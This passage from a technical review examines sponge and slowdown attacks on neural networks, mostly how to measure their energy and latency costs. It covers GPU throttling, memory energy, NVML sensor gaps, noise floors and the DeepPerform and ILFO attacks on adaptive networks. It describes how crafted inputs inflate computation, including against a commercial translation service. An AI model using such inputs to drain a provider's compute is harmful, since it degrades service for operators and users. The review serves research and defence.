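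Energy can even fall as latency rises. Chung and colleagues cut the energy per response of Llama 3.1 8B by 44% compared with the fastest configuration by choosing among GPUs and settings, but tokens were generated more slowly. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covered 1,858 configurations on H100 and B200 GPUs and found that differences in GPU utilisation alone could change energy three- to fivefold.

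### Frequency scaling and throttling

Modern processors switch between paired frequency and voltage settings, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. They speed up under load and slow down when idle. Throttling lowers the frequency to keep power or temperature within a limit.

Throttling can take several seconds to begin. In *Hertzbleed*, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues ran a mix of integer and floating-point arithmetic on an Intel i7-9700, a desktop CPU. The CPU ran at 4.5 GHz for about eight seconds, exceeding its rated power of 65 watts, then dropped to 3.9–4.0 GHz, which brought power down to 65 watts. With integer arithmetic alone, the drop came after ten seconds and was smaller. A single attacked input may therefore finish before throttling starts, but a steady stream of them may run long enough to trigger it.

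The limit that a chip reaches first determines whether extra activity increases its running time or its power. Taneja and colleagues ran loops of different instructions on several GPUs. An Nvidia RTX 3060 stayed at 1.905 GHz, so more demanding instructions increased its power but did not slow its clock. An AMD RX 6600 reached its 100-watt limit and slowed from about 2.5 GHz to as little as 2.16 GHz. Two tasks that run at a chip's power limit draw the same power, so their energy ratio equals their latency ratio. A MacBook Air, which has no fan, reached a temperature limit instead, and both its power and its frequency varied.

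Whether a throttled task needs more energy in total depends on the voltage. A fixed calculation takes roughly a fixed number of clock cycles, which is frequency multiplied by time. Multiplying the formula for dynamic power by time therefore gives

dynamic energy = activity × capacitance × voltage² × number of cycles.

The dynamic energy a task uses does not depend directly on clock frequency, so a slower clock saves dynamic energy only if the voltage also falls. The task also takes longer, so the chip draws static power for longer. Suppose a task takes 10 seconds at full speed, the chip draws 100 watts of dynamic power and 50 watts of static power, and the leakage current stays constant.

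| Clock speed | Voltage | Time | Dynamic energy | Static energy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 100% | 10 s | 1,000 J | 500 J | 1,500 J |
| Half | 90% | 20 s | 810 J | 900 J | 1,710 J |
| Half | 80% | 20 s | 640 J | 800 J | 1,440 J |

Throttling can raise or lower the energy a task uses. Shumailov and colleagues report that it increased the total energy of their tasks, because the longer running time outweighed the lower power. The M1's GPU, running a loop of divisions, drew 11.9 watts at 1.28 GHz in the Mac Mini and 5.1 watts at 0.89 GHz in the throttled MacBook Air, or 9.3 and 5.7 nanojoules per cycle. The throttled GPU would therefore take 44% longer over the same number of cycles but use 38% less energy. When the M1's CPU ran additions, throttling lowered its clock speed only from 3.2 to 3.0 GHz, and it used 9% more energy per cycle than in the cooler Mac Mini. These figures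 exclude the rest of the computer, which also draws power until the task finishes.

### The energy of moving data

Fetching a number from memory can take far more energy than calculating with it. For their ASIC simulator, Shumailov and colleagues assumed that accessing a 32-bit value in DRAM, the main memory outside the processor, takes 1,950 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and that a multiplication takes 3.7. One memory access therefore used as much energy as about 527 multiplications. The figures come from a 2014 paper by Mark Horowitz and apply to chips made with a 45-nanometre process, which was already old in 2020.

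The memory figure may also have been too high by a factor of two. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) reports that Horowitz gave a range of 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit access. The midpoint is 1,950 picojoules, which suggests that Shumailov and colleagues applied a 64-bit figure to 32-bit values.

For newer hardware, *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* gives 1.31 picojoules for a 32-bit operation on a 7-nanometre chip and about 1,300 picojoules for a 64-bit access to DDR5, the memory in recent PCs and servers. The DDR5 figure equals the bottom of Horowitz's range, so it may be a reused older estimate rather than a new measurement.

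Data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. *RPU* (2026) cites 3.44 picojoules per bit for HBM3e, a current version. *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory* (Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues, 2026) projects 6.24 to 6.73 picojoules per bit for its successor, HBM4, using a model based on measurements of 36 older chips. HBM4 is unlikely to need nearly twice the energy of HBM3e, so the two estimates probably count different things. The table converts all these figures to 32 bits and uses 1.31 picojoules per operation in every row but the first.

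| Memory | Energy per 32 bits | Equivalent number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM, as assumed in the sponge simulator | 1,950 pJ | 527 |
| DDR5 | about 650 pJ | about 500 |
| HBM3e | 110 pJ | 84 |
| HBM4 (projected) | 200–215 pJ | 152–164 |

With HBM, the energy used by arithmetic relative to memory access is three to six times what it was in the simulator. The same attack could therefore produce a different energy ratio if the simulator used newer figures. Memory still uses a lot of power, however. Olgun and colleagues measured up to 248 watts for the memory of Nvidia H200 GPUs, about 35% of the 700-watt budget.

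These figures also show that energy can rise faster than latency in the 4,096 × 4,096 layer from the previous section. Reading its 16-bit weights once from HBM3e takes about 0.92 millijoules. The arithmetic takes at most 0.04 millijoules for one input and at most 2.8 millijoules for 64. Going from 1 input to 64 multiplies the energy for memory and arithmetic by up to 3.9, while the GPU's minimum possible time rises by a factor of only 1.03. The calculation leaves out static power, which would bring the energy ratio closer to the latency ratio.

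### Energy and time ratios on one GPU

Sponge examples, inputs that Shumailov and colleagues designed to waste energy, allow a direct comparison of energy and latency. The team ran them on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti and divided each measurement by the corresponding one for natural text of the same length. CoLA, MNLI and WSC are language-understanding tests, and the last two rows are translation tasks.

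| Task and input length | Energy ratio | Time ratio | Energy ratio / time ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA, 15 characters | 1.11 | 0.92 | 1.21 |
| CoLA, 30 characters | 1.28 | 0.82 | 1.56 |
| CoLA, 50 characters | 2.06 | 1.27 | 1.62 |
| MNLI, 50 characters | 2.16 | 1.30 | 1.66 |
| WSC, 30 characters | 16.13 | 11.04 | 1.46 |
| English to French, 15 characters | 4.32 | 3.89 | 1.11 |
| English to German, 15 characters | 27.84 | 24.18 | 1.15 |

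Across all the tasks in this comparison, the factor by which energy rose was 1.11 to 1.66 times the factor by which time rose. This ratio, which the original column heading mislabels as time over energy, is the factor by which average power increased. In the WSC row, average power rose from about 119 to 173 watts, still well below the card's 250-watt limit.

The understanding tests need only one pass through the network. In that pass, an input that splits into more tokens can occupy cores that would otherwise be idle, which raises power more than time. An attack on a translation model mainly adds more passes at similar power, so energy and time rise by almost the same proportion.

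For the two shorter CoLA inputs, energy rose while time fell. The GPU may have responded to the heavier load by switching to a faster mode. Shumailov and colleagues saw it alternate between running fast, which heated it, and running slowly to cool down. Each inference took only 20 to 30 milliseconds, so such changes could easily hide the effect of the input.

Energy doesn't always rise faster than time, even on the GTX 1080 Ti. When the team reused sponge examples made for one translation model, time rose faster than energy in three of four tests on this GPU, including the largest attack (43.0 times the time and 40.9 times the energy). On a CPU, energy rose faster in all four. NMTSloth, which also lengthens translations, reduced average power by about a fifth on the same model of GPU. The increase in energy on the GTX 1080 Ti therefore ranges from 0.8 to 1.66 times the increase in time, so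 no single factor can convert a latency ratio into an energy ratio.

This matters when the attacker or researcher can measure only time. With inputs of 50 characters, Shumailov and colleagues raised the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from 1 millisecond to 6 seconds, and inferred that energy use had probably also risen by a factor in the thousands. That inference holds only if the server was computing, rather than waiting, for most of those seconds. Krupp, Banwari and colleagues (2026) made a similar inference more carefully in *This Is Taking Too Long*. They compared response times from commercial language models with those of equivalent models on their own machines, inferred which GPU the provider was using, and based their energy estimates on that GPU.

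### Power that depends on the data

A processor can draw different amounts of power for two inputs that require exactly the same operations. It represents numbers as bits, and its circuits use dynamic energy when a bit changes from 0 to 1 or back. Numbers that differ in many bits from the ones before them therefore use more dynamic energy.

In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied large matrices on an A100 GPU and an AMD EPYC server CPU. They filled the matrices with either one repeated value or random numbers.

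| Processor | Power, repeated value | Power, random numbers | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 239 W | 398 W | about 4% slower |
| AMD EPYC | 158 W | 188 W | almost none |

On the A100, random numbers multiplied energy by about 1.7 and time by 1.04. The GPU slowed slightly, probably because it had reached its 400-watt limit. The CPU was at 67% of its rated power and didn't slow down.

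Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024), in *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, used matrices small enough to avoid throttling an A100. Changing only the values altered power by up to 38%, while running time stayed constant to within microseconds. They saw similar trends on a V100 and an H100, and weaker ones on a Quadro RTX 6000. They suspect that bit changes are the cause but haven't confirmed it. Memory power also depends on the data. In the older HBM2 chips that Olgun and colleagues tested, data that changed every signal on one set of internal wires took 29.4% more power than constant data.

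If the processor is at its power limit, the data can affect its speed too. Hertzbleed, an attack that Wang and colleagues disclosed in 2022, uses this to steal cryptographic keys by timing a server's responses. In one experiment, they repeatedly shifted the bits of a number on the i7-9700. The CPU alternated between 4.3 and 4.4 GHz and spent more time at the lower frequency when the number contained more ones, so the speed differed by at most about 2%. Some instructions used so little power that the researchers had to run other work in the background before the CPU would throttle.

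Gregersen and colleagues found that replacing random values with zeros generally lowered power, even though the GPU still performed every multiplication. A computational-cost attack that makes activations denser could therefore increase a GPU's energy use without slowing it down. The size of the effect is hard to predict because it depends on where the zeros are. In experiments by Bhalachandra and colleagues, some matrices that were half zeros required as much power as fully random ones, because the values kept alternating between zero and a random number. Both teams used artificial matrices, whose patterns may differ greatly from those in a real network's activations.

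## How are latency and energy measured, and how large are the errors?

An error in either the attacked or the benign measurement changes the ratio between them. A 10% error hardly matters if an attack multiplies latency by 20. But extra image tokens slowed one robot-control model by only 7% on an H100, and careless measurement can create or hide a difference of that size.

### Timing a network

A CPU queues kernels for the GPU and moves on without waiting for them to finish, so a timer that stops once the last kernel is queued may miss much of the GPU's work. When Vellaisamy and colleagues ran GPT-2, launching the kernels took 1.1 times as long for 16 inputs as for one, so such a timer would have shown only that increase for 16 times the arithmetic. The program has to make the CPU wait for the GPU to finish before reading the clock.

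The first run of a network is usually slow because the software has to load libraries, reserve memory and choose algorithms. *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (Sinha, Guliani and colleagues, 2022) therefore discarded one warm-up run before timing 100 repetitions of a matrix multiplication. The chip's temperature takes longer to stabilise. In one experiment with a small image model, Shumailov and colleagues processed about 30,000 inputs before it did. They also mixed benign and attacked inputs in random order. Running all the benign inputs first, on a cool chip, might have made the attacked ones appear to need more time or energy because of heat alone.

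A cold processor is sometimes the realistic case, since a camera that wakes once a minute may run its network cold every time. Researchers can measure with the processor warm or cold, but they need to use the same state for benign and attacked inputs.

Fixing the clock speed makes timings more repeatable, but it can hide throttling that an attack would cause in practice. It also usually requires administrator rights. Sinha and colleagues didn't have them on the large clusters they tested, so they checked that all GPUs had the same settings and logged the actual frequency. On one cluster, V100s with a maximum setting of 1,530 MHz ran at 1,300 to 1,440 MHz.

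Other programs running on the same machine also add variation. *Decomposing Runtime, Kernel, and Quantization Speedups via a Matched FP16 Intermediate* (2026) reports three runs of a language model on a shared machine with RTX A5000 GPUs. Two runs produced 209 and 213 tokens per second, but the third produced only 164, probably because of scheduling delays. With a larger model spread over several GPUs, run-to-run variation was between 1% and 18%, and was lowest when the batch was large enough to keep the GPUs fully busy.

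### What each energy instrument covers

Researchers can measure power or energy with sensors inside the computer or a meter outside it. These instruments cover different parts of the machine.

| Instrument | Covers | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| RAPL (Intel CPUs) | The CPU package; on many servers, main memory as a separate reading | GPU, fans, losses in the power supply |
| NVML (Nvidia graphics cards) | The whole board, including the GPU's own memory | The CPU that launches the kernels, and main memory |
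| Board sensors (Nvidia Jetson) | The computing module or single supply lines, depending on the model | Attached devices such as cameras |
| Wall meter | The whole computer, including power-supply losses | Nothing in the computer, but it can't separate the parts |
| Battery-drain test | The whole device, including screen and radio | Nothing in the device, but it can't separate the parts |

*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (2026) cites a 99% correlation between RAPL (Running Average Power Limit) readings and mains power on Intel CPUs, but no comparable test for AMD CPUs. A high correlation means that the two readings rise and fall together, so RAPL could show half the mains power throughout and still correlate perfectly.

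The Nvidia Management Library (NVML) provides readings for a whole GPU board, and the command-line program nvidia-smi displays them. RAPL covers a CPU package, so its energy readings aren't comparable with NVML's. For one translation model given a benign input, Shumailov and colleagues measured 23.3 joules on a CPU with RAPL and 6.4 joules on a GPU with NVML. The GPU figure omits the energy used by the CPU that was launching the GPU's kernels, so these measurements don't show that the GPU saved 73% of the energy.

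The choice of instrument also affects the energy ratio measured on a single computer. Suppose that a GPU board draws 100 watts for a benign input, the CPU 50 and the rest of the computer another 50. An attack raises the board's power to 200 watts without changing the running time or the power of the other parts. The energy ratio is then 2.0 for the board, measured by NVML, 1.0 for the CPU, measured by RAPL, and 1.5 for the whole computer, measured by a wall meter.

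On a large server, a wall meter can understate the relative increase caused by an attack much more. *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks* (2025) used a calibrated meter connected to all four power supplies of a machine with four H100s, two server CPUs and 2,000 gigabytes of memory. If an attack used only one of those GPUs, the meter would include the power of the other three in the measurements both with and without the attack.

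Battery-drain tests come closest to measuring what phone owners care about, but they are coarse. A 15 watt-hour battery holds 54,000 joules, so 1% of its charge is 540 joules. At 0.03 joules per inference, the network would have to run 18,000 times to lower the displayed charge by one percentage point, if nothing else used power.

Comparisons between types of chip often combine measurements from different instruments. In *Energy and Temperature Analysis of AI/Machine Learning Algorithms on Different Hardware Systems*, Karia, Isik and colleagues report that one kind of network needed 76 times less energy on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits, than on a CPU, and 23 times less than on a GPU. They measured the CPUs and GPUs with built-in sensors but estimated the FPGAs' energy use with the manufacturer's simulation software. One of their two methods for CPUs and GPUs used peak power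 and the other used average power. Some of the reported difference may therefore be due to the instruments, and the published figures don't show how much.

### Gaps in GPU power readings

In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested how nvidia-smi produces its power readings. They tested more than 70 Nvidia GPUs with a program that switches each one between high and low power. For some of the GPUs, they also placed a meter between the power supply and the card.

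Nvidia's documentation gave the accuracy of its power readings as ±5 watts. Yang and colleagues found that the error was instead proportional to the power, usually within ±5%, which is up to 35 watts on a 700-watt GPU. On any one card, the reading rose almost exactly in line with the true power, so the error largely cancels in the ratio of two readings from the same card. The error doesn't cancel between different cards. For example, if one card reads 5% high and another reads 5% low, the ratio of their readings is about 1.1 when they draw equal power.

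Timing causes larger errors. The A100 updates its power reading every 100 milliseconds but averages over only 25 of them, so the reading misses three quarters of the running time. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading averages over one second. Suppose an A100 alternates between 25 milliseconds at 400 watts and 75 milliseconds at 100 watts. Its true average is 175 watts, but the reading could be anything from 100 to 400, depending on when the sensor's window falls. The user can't control this timing, because the cycle starts when the computer boots. In one test, the same program on the same A100 gave readings from 80 to 200 watts.

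An average over a full second leaves no such gap, but it responds slowly. For a program that runs for 50 milliseconds, most of the reading reflects what the GPU was doing before the program started.

Yang and colleagues measured nine programs, including ResNet-50 and BERT. When they ran each program once and took nvidia-smi's figures at face value, the energy was wrong by 39% on average and by up to 70%. They then developed a better procedure:

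- Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
- On GPUs with a gap, insert eight short pauses so that the sensor's window falls on different parts of the program.
- Repeat the whole measurement four times, with random delays in between.
- Discard the readings from the start, while they are still rising, and correct the rest for the sensor's delay.

This reduced the average error to 5%, about the error of the sensor itself.

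Shumailov and colleagues made the sponge measurements using NVML on a GTX 1080 Ti, where the reading covers 10 of every 20 milliseconds. A short language-understanding input took 20 to 30 milliseconds, so one inference spanned only one or two readings. They acknowledged that such short runs were hard to measure accurately even with repetition. An attacked translation that ran for two seconds spanned about a hundred readings. The energy ratios of 1.1 to 1.3 for short inputs are therefore much less certain than the ratios above 20 for translation.

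The problem persists on newer hardware. The GH200 combines an Nvidia CPU and GPU in one package. Yang and colleagues found that its "instant" GPU reading also rose when only the CPU was busy, and that it covered only 20 of every 100 milliseconds of GPU activity. *PowerSensor3* (2025) compares NVML with a fast external sensor on an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card. NVML missed the short dips in power between phases of a program, and the card took more than a second to return to idle power after the work finished. Including that second in the energy of a 20-millisecond inference gives a ratio much closer to 1 than leaving it out. On an AMD W7700, though, the built-in readings matched the external sensor closely.

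Many Nvidia GPUs also have a counter of the total energy used, in millijoules. The difference between its readings before and after a task gives the energy used in between, without sampling power and summing it over time. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter as its main measure for that reason, and uses power readings only as a rough check.

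### The MelT protocol

In *MelT*, Camargo (2026) applied such a procedure to computations that last less than a millisecond on a data-centre GPU. The MelT method converts sound into the features that speech recognisers take as input. The conventional method uses a fast Fourier transform, whereas MelT uses one large matrix multiplication, which needs more arithmetic but suits GPUs better. The study compares the resources that two computations use on several devices, as a study of attacks would, although it isn't about attacks.

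To measure latency, Camargo ran each method 50 times as a warm-up, then timed 200 more calls and took their median. Camargo repeated this trial 20 times and reported the median of the 20 results. The Nvidia GPUs ran nothing else. Camargo freshly booted the Apple computers, controlled them remotely without a graphical session, and waited until background processes used less than 5 to 10% of the CPU.

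For energy on the Nvidia GPUs, Camargo read the cumulative counter before and after a long series of calls and divided the difference by the number of calls. The counter advances in steps, so each series continued until it had advanced by at least 30 steps, which keeps an error of one step to at most about 3%. The result was within 1.0% of median power multiplied by median time. Both figures come from the same board and probably the same sensor, so this check would not reveal a sensor that reads 5% high.

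Apple's devices have no energy counter, so Camargo sampled the GPU's power with Apple's powermetrics tool and added it up over time to get the energy. There was no second figure to check this result against. The Apple readings cover only the GPU, while the Nvidia readings cover the whole board, so Camargo compared the conventional method with MelT only within each platform. Both ratios in the table are the conventional method's value divided by MelT's, for 160 seconds of sound.

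| Device | Latency ratio | Energy ratio | Power, conventional method | Power, MelT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2.09 | 2.63 | 495 W | 392 W |
| V100 | 1.64 | 1.44 | 237 W | 270 W |
| Apple M4 Pro | 2.80 | 2.68 | 16.5 W | 16.7 W |
| Apple A18 Pro | 3.29 | 3.03 | 3.4 W | 3.8 W |

The method with more arithmetic was faster and used less energy on all four devices, but by different factors. These factors also depended on the software. With MLX, another Apple software library, the latency ratio on the M4 Pro was only 1.26.

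Even with this much care, ratios are uncertain when their denominators are small. Camargo also compared MelT with TorchAudio, a widely used audio library. On the A18 Pro, TorchAudio used 2.89 times as much energy as MelT, but the 90% confidence interval ran from 2.70 to 6.34 because MelT used so little energy.

### Differences between machines of the same model

Two GPUs of the same model don't run at exactly the same speed. Small manufacturing differences affect how much current each chip leaks and what frequency it can sustain within its power limit, and cooling varies with position in a rack.

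Sinha and colleagues measured how much running times vary among identical GPUs within each of five large clusters, which had from several hundred to 27,648 GPUs each. Excluding outliers, the range of running times was 7 to 9% of the median for matrix multiplication, 22% for training ResNet-50 and only 1% for PageRank, a memory-bound program whose speed depends less on the clock. The slowest outliers took 1.5 times as long as the median GPU for matrix multiplication and 3.5 times as long for ResNet-50. Temperature explained only part of the variation, since GPUs at the same temperature could differ by 10%.

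Later GPUs vary too. Golden, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, timed matrix multiplications on more than 20,000 Nvidia GPUs, from the V100 to the H200. Run times varied by 1.6 to 14% between GPUs, depending on the GPU type and the data centre. When they repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times on one typical GPU, run times varied by 1.0 to 6.5%. Temperature limits accounted for 76% of the frequency changes during those repetitions.

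Repeating a measurement on one card averages out that card's variation over time but not its difference from other cards. According to *PAL* (2024), slow GPUs in a cluster stay slow. *GEM* (2026) also found that the same GPUs were fastest and slowest at every batch size, and that the gap between them widened as the batch grew, because larger batches bring each GPU closer to its thermal limit. An attack that increases a GPU's load could widen the gap in the same way, so the cost ratio could differ between two cards of the same model.

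Shumailov and colleagues report a far larger discrepancy between two servers with similar configurations. When they searched for sponge examples using measured cost alone, energy and latency sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between the servers. They don't explain why or say whether the benign costs differed as much as the attacked ones. Variation between chips is much too small to explain a factor of 10, so differences in software, cooling or other load seem more likely. If the servers differed tenfold on benign inputs too, the ratio of attacked to benign cost on either server could still be sound. But dividing an attacked cost from one server by a benign cost from the other could turn a true ratio of 26 into anything from 2.6 to 260.

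### The noise floor

The noise floor is the smallest difference that a measurement setup can tell from chance. It depends on how much single runs vary and on how many there are. A standard approximation for the number of runs needed in each group, benign and attacked, is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (SD / difference)².

SD is the standard deviation of single runs, and both SD and the difference are percentages of the benign mean. Using 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a nonexistent difference to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

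Shumailov and colleagues saw a standard deviation of over 15% in the GPU energy of an image model. With that much variation, a researcher needs about 1,570 runs per group (2 × 7.84 × 10²) to detect a difference of 1.5%. The table gives the number of runs for other cases.

| Standard deviation | Difference of 1.5% | Difference of 5% | Difference of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1,568 | 142 | 36 |
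| 5% | 175 | 16 | 4 |
| 2% | 28 | 3 | 1 |

The formula is unreliable for very small groups, so its lowest results indicate only that a few runs are enough. Because the required number of runs grows with the square of the standard deviation, steadier measurement conditions help more than additional runs. Reducing the deviation from 15% to 5% cuts the required number of runs by a factor of nine.

Solving for the difference gives the noise floor of an existing experiment:

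smallest detectable difference ≈ 4 × SD / √n.

With a standard deviation of 15% and 100 runs per group, the noise floor is about 6%. Such an experiment could barely detect a 7% slowdown, and finding no effect wouldn't rule out a 3% slowdown.

Both formulas assume that the runs are independent, but consecutive runs on one machine often aren't. In several of the RTX A5000 tests, the first three runs were fast and the last two were about a quarter slower. If the first three had used benign inputs and the last two attacked ones, the drift would have looked like a successful attack. Running the inputs in random order protects against this. Timing each attacked input right after its benign original and analysing the differences within pairs also helps, because slow drift then affects both halves of a pair almost equally.

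More runs also can't correct for a sensor that reads 5% high or a card that is slower than most. The 1,570 runs per group may be plenty for a claim about one particular card, but a claim about the GPU model would still rest on a sample of one card.

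## Do attacks on adaptive networks slow CPUs and GPUs equally?

An attack on an adaptive network makes it run parts that it would normally skip. These parts take time on any processor, so more FLOPs should mean more latency, but the size of the slowdown can differ between processors. In the fullest comparison so far, from 2022, one set of altered images increased latency by 210% on a small computer's CPU and by 76% on its GPU.

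### Skipping blocks and stopping early

A block-skipping network consists of blocks of a few layers each, and each block adds its result to its input. If the network skips a block, the input passes unchanged to the next block, which can still use it. A small decision unit scores each block based on the image, and the network runs the block only if its score reaches a threshold.

An early-exit network has additional classifiers partway through. Usually, as *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) describes, the network returns a classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers if that classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold. In both designs, the owner chooses the threshold, which trades accuracy against computation.

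The number of FLOPs for an image x is the sum over the blocks that run:

FLOPs(x) = Σ W_i × R_i(x),

where W_i is the number of FLOPs in block i, and R_i(x) is 1 if the block runs on x and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker changes the pixels slightly so that more of the R_i become 1.

Haque, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) introduced *ILFO*, which they believed to be the first attack on the energy use of adaptive networks. It adjusts each image step by step, using the network's intermediate outputs as a proxy for energy, and it eliminated up to 100% of the network's FLOPs savings. In *DeepPerform*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) replaced the step-by-step search with a second neural network, trained once for each target. It produces an altered image in less than 10 milliseconds, while ILFO took 28 to 177 seconds. They intended it as a testing tool to help developers find inputs that require heavy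 computation before releasing a model.

They tested it on five combinations of a network and a dataset of small images. SkipNet and BlockDrop, which skip blocks, classified objects in CIFAR-10. DeepShallow (also known as a Shallow-Deep Network), which exits early, classified objects in CIFAR-100 and, in a separate version, house numbers in SVHN. RaNet, which adapts both its depth and the resolution at which it processes the image, classified objects in CIFAR-100.

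The main test machine was an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots and similar devices, with a four-core ARM CPU and a 256-core GPU. Chen and colleagues altered 1,000 test images for each combination and ran each altered image at least ten times, with no other application running. They trained one version of the attack to limit the overall change to an image (L2) and another to limit the change to any single pixel (L∞).

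### What the correlations show

Because measuring latency is slow and noisy, Chen and colleagues wanted to use FLOPs instead when training the attack. To justify this, they ran the unaltered test images on the TX2 and calculated how closely FLOPs correlated with latency.

| Network and images | Correlation on the CPU | Correlation on the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
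| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| DeepShallow, SVHN | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The correlations with energy were similar, from 0.53 to 0.99. Because the values were much the same on both processors, the team concluded that FLOPs are a hardware-independent way to approximate an adaptive network's performance. They had reason to expect this, because even a GPU has to run blocks one after another, and an adaptive network's blocks are much alike, so each additional block should add about the same latency and energy.

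That is a good argument that more blocks take more time on every processor, but it doesn't show that latency grows by the same percentage on each. A correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, regardless of the line's slope or intercept. Suppose processor A takes 1 millisecond per million FLOPs, while processor B takes 0.2 milliseconds per million plus a fixed 200 milliseconds. An attack that raises the count from 50 to 250 million FLOPs would increase latency by 400% on A (from 50 to 250 milliseconds) but by only about 19% on B (from 210 to 250 milliseconds).

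| | Benign latency | Latency under attack | Ratio | Correlation with FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor A | 50 ms | 250 ms | 5.0 | 1 |
| Processor B | 210 ms | 250 ms | 1.19 | 1 |

Both correlations are perfect, yet the attack multiplies latency by 5 on one processor and barely affects it on the other. Predicting this ratio requires each processor's fixed latency and slope, which can't be determined from the correlation alone.

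Some of the correlations are also low. SkipNet's correlation of 0.48 between FLOPs and GPU latency means that FLOPs account for only 23% (0.48²) of the variation in latency. This may be partly because SkipNet's highest FLOP count on a test image was only 1.7 times its lowest, compared with 6.5 times for DeepShallow. The same amount of timing noise lowers the correlation more when the range of FLOPs is narrow.

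### One board, two processors

The table gives the mean increases in FLOPs and latency for the L2 version of DeepPerform. The last two columns show the scaling share, which is the fraction of benign latency that grows with FLOPs, calculated by dividing the increase in latency by the increase in FLOPs.

| Network and images | FLOPs | CPU latency | GPU latency | Scaling share, CPU | Scaling share, GPU |
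|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | +31% | +25% | +14% | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | +38% | +18% | +10% | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | +182% | +40% | +51% | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | +158% | +134% | +103% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| DeepShallow, SVHN | +228% | +210% | +76% | 0.92 | 0.33 |

Latency rose on both processors in every row, but always by less than FLOPs, and in four rows the CPU slowed down more than the GPU. The difference is largest for DeepShallow on SVHN, where GPU latency rose by only about a third as much as CPU latency, even though the correlation was slightly higher on the GPU. Estimating the delay directly from the increase in FLOPs would be nearly accurate for the CPU but would overstate the GPU's delay by a factor of about three.

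Energy rose by about the same proportion as latency in this test. For DeepShallow on SVHN, energy rose by 215% on the CPU and 92% on the GPU. Dividing the energy ratios by the latency ratios suggests that the attacks increased average power by at most 4% on the CPU and 11% on the GPU, in either version of DeepPerform.

The TX2's GPU took longer than its CPU to process unaltered images for all five combinations, and about 2.3 times as long for DeepShallow on SVHN. A smaller percentage slowdown on the GPU therefore doesn't mean that the GPU is faster. These networks processed one 32 × 32 pixel image at a time, which gives a GPU little to do in parallel.

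The percentages average each image's own increase, so they are dominated by easy images, which normally need little computation. If one image needs 40 million FLOPs and another 250 million, and the attack makes both need 250 million, the individual increases are 525% and 0%, with a mean of 262%, but the total rises only 72%, from 290 to 500 million. DeepShallow needed 161 million FLOPs for an average SVHN image and 253 million for the one that needed the most, which probably ran the whole network. Forcing every image through the whole network would therefore increase the total by about 57%, although the mean increase per image is 228%. The total matters more for battery life over thousands of images, while a user waiting for a single answer is affected more by the increase for that image.

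This averaging also affects the fitted scaling shares. If a processor's fixed cost equals the time for 80 million FLOPs, the scaling share is 0.33 for an image that needs 40 million (40/120) but 0.76 for one that needs 250 million (250/330). Dividing one mean by the other gives

fitted share = Σ s_i (r_i − 1) / Σ (r_i − 1),

where s_i is the scaling share for image i and r_i is the ratio by which its FLOPs rise. Images with the largest increases count most, and those are the ones that normally exit early. The 0.92 and 0.33 describe mainly such images.

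The timings on benign images support the CPU's share of 0.92 but not the GPU's share of 0.33. FLOPs varied 6.5-fold across the SVHN images. On the CPU, the slowest image took about 7 times as long as the fastest, roughly what a share of 0.92 predicts. On the GPU, a share of 0.33 predicts a factor of 2.8, but the slowest image took 27 times as long as the fastest. One unusually fast or slow run could have distorted that range, or the GPU may have been in a different state during the two tests, such as a different clock speed. Either way, 0.33 is a poor basis for predicting how much another attack would slow the GPU.

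Some rows of the published FLOPs figures are probably copies. For BlockDrop and both DeepShallow combinations, the L2 and L∞ versions of DeepPerform have the same mean and maximum increases to two decimal places, and so do the two versions of ILFO. Two separately trained attacks are very unlikely to agree so closely. An error in these rows would change the scaling shares but not the comparison between the processors, which doesn't use the FLOPs.

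The L∞ version is a rough repeat of that comparison. DeepShallow's latency on SVHN rose by 257% on the CPU and 72% on the GPU, so the large gap appeared in both versions. Other results were less stable. DeepPerform raised RaNet's FLOPs by 182% in both versions, but raised its CPU latency by 40% in one and 141% in the other.

### Maximum increases on four processors

Chen and colleagues then ran the altered images on a server with an Intel Xeon E5-2660 v3 CPU and an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti GPU, the same processor models used to test NMTSloth. For these two processors, they report only the largest increase for any image. The table compares those maximums with the ones for the TX2, again for the L2 version.

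| Network and images | FLOPs | TX2 CPU latency | TX2 GPU latency | Xeon latency | GTX 1080 Ti latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkipNet, CIFAR-10 | +82% | +46% | +18% | +37% | +25% |
| BlockDrop, CIFAR-10 | +189% | +133% | +42% | +77% | +64% |
| RaNet, CIFAR-100 | +499% | +624% | +924% | +1,019% | +938% |
| DeepShallow, CIFAR-100 | +552% | +464% | +370% | +567% | +414% |
| DeepShallow, SVHN | +498% | +1,496% | +244% | +236% | +311% |

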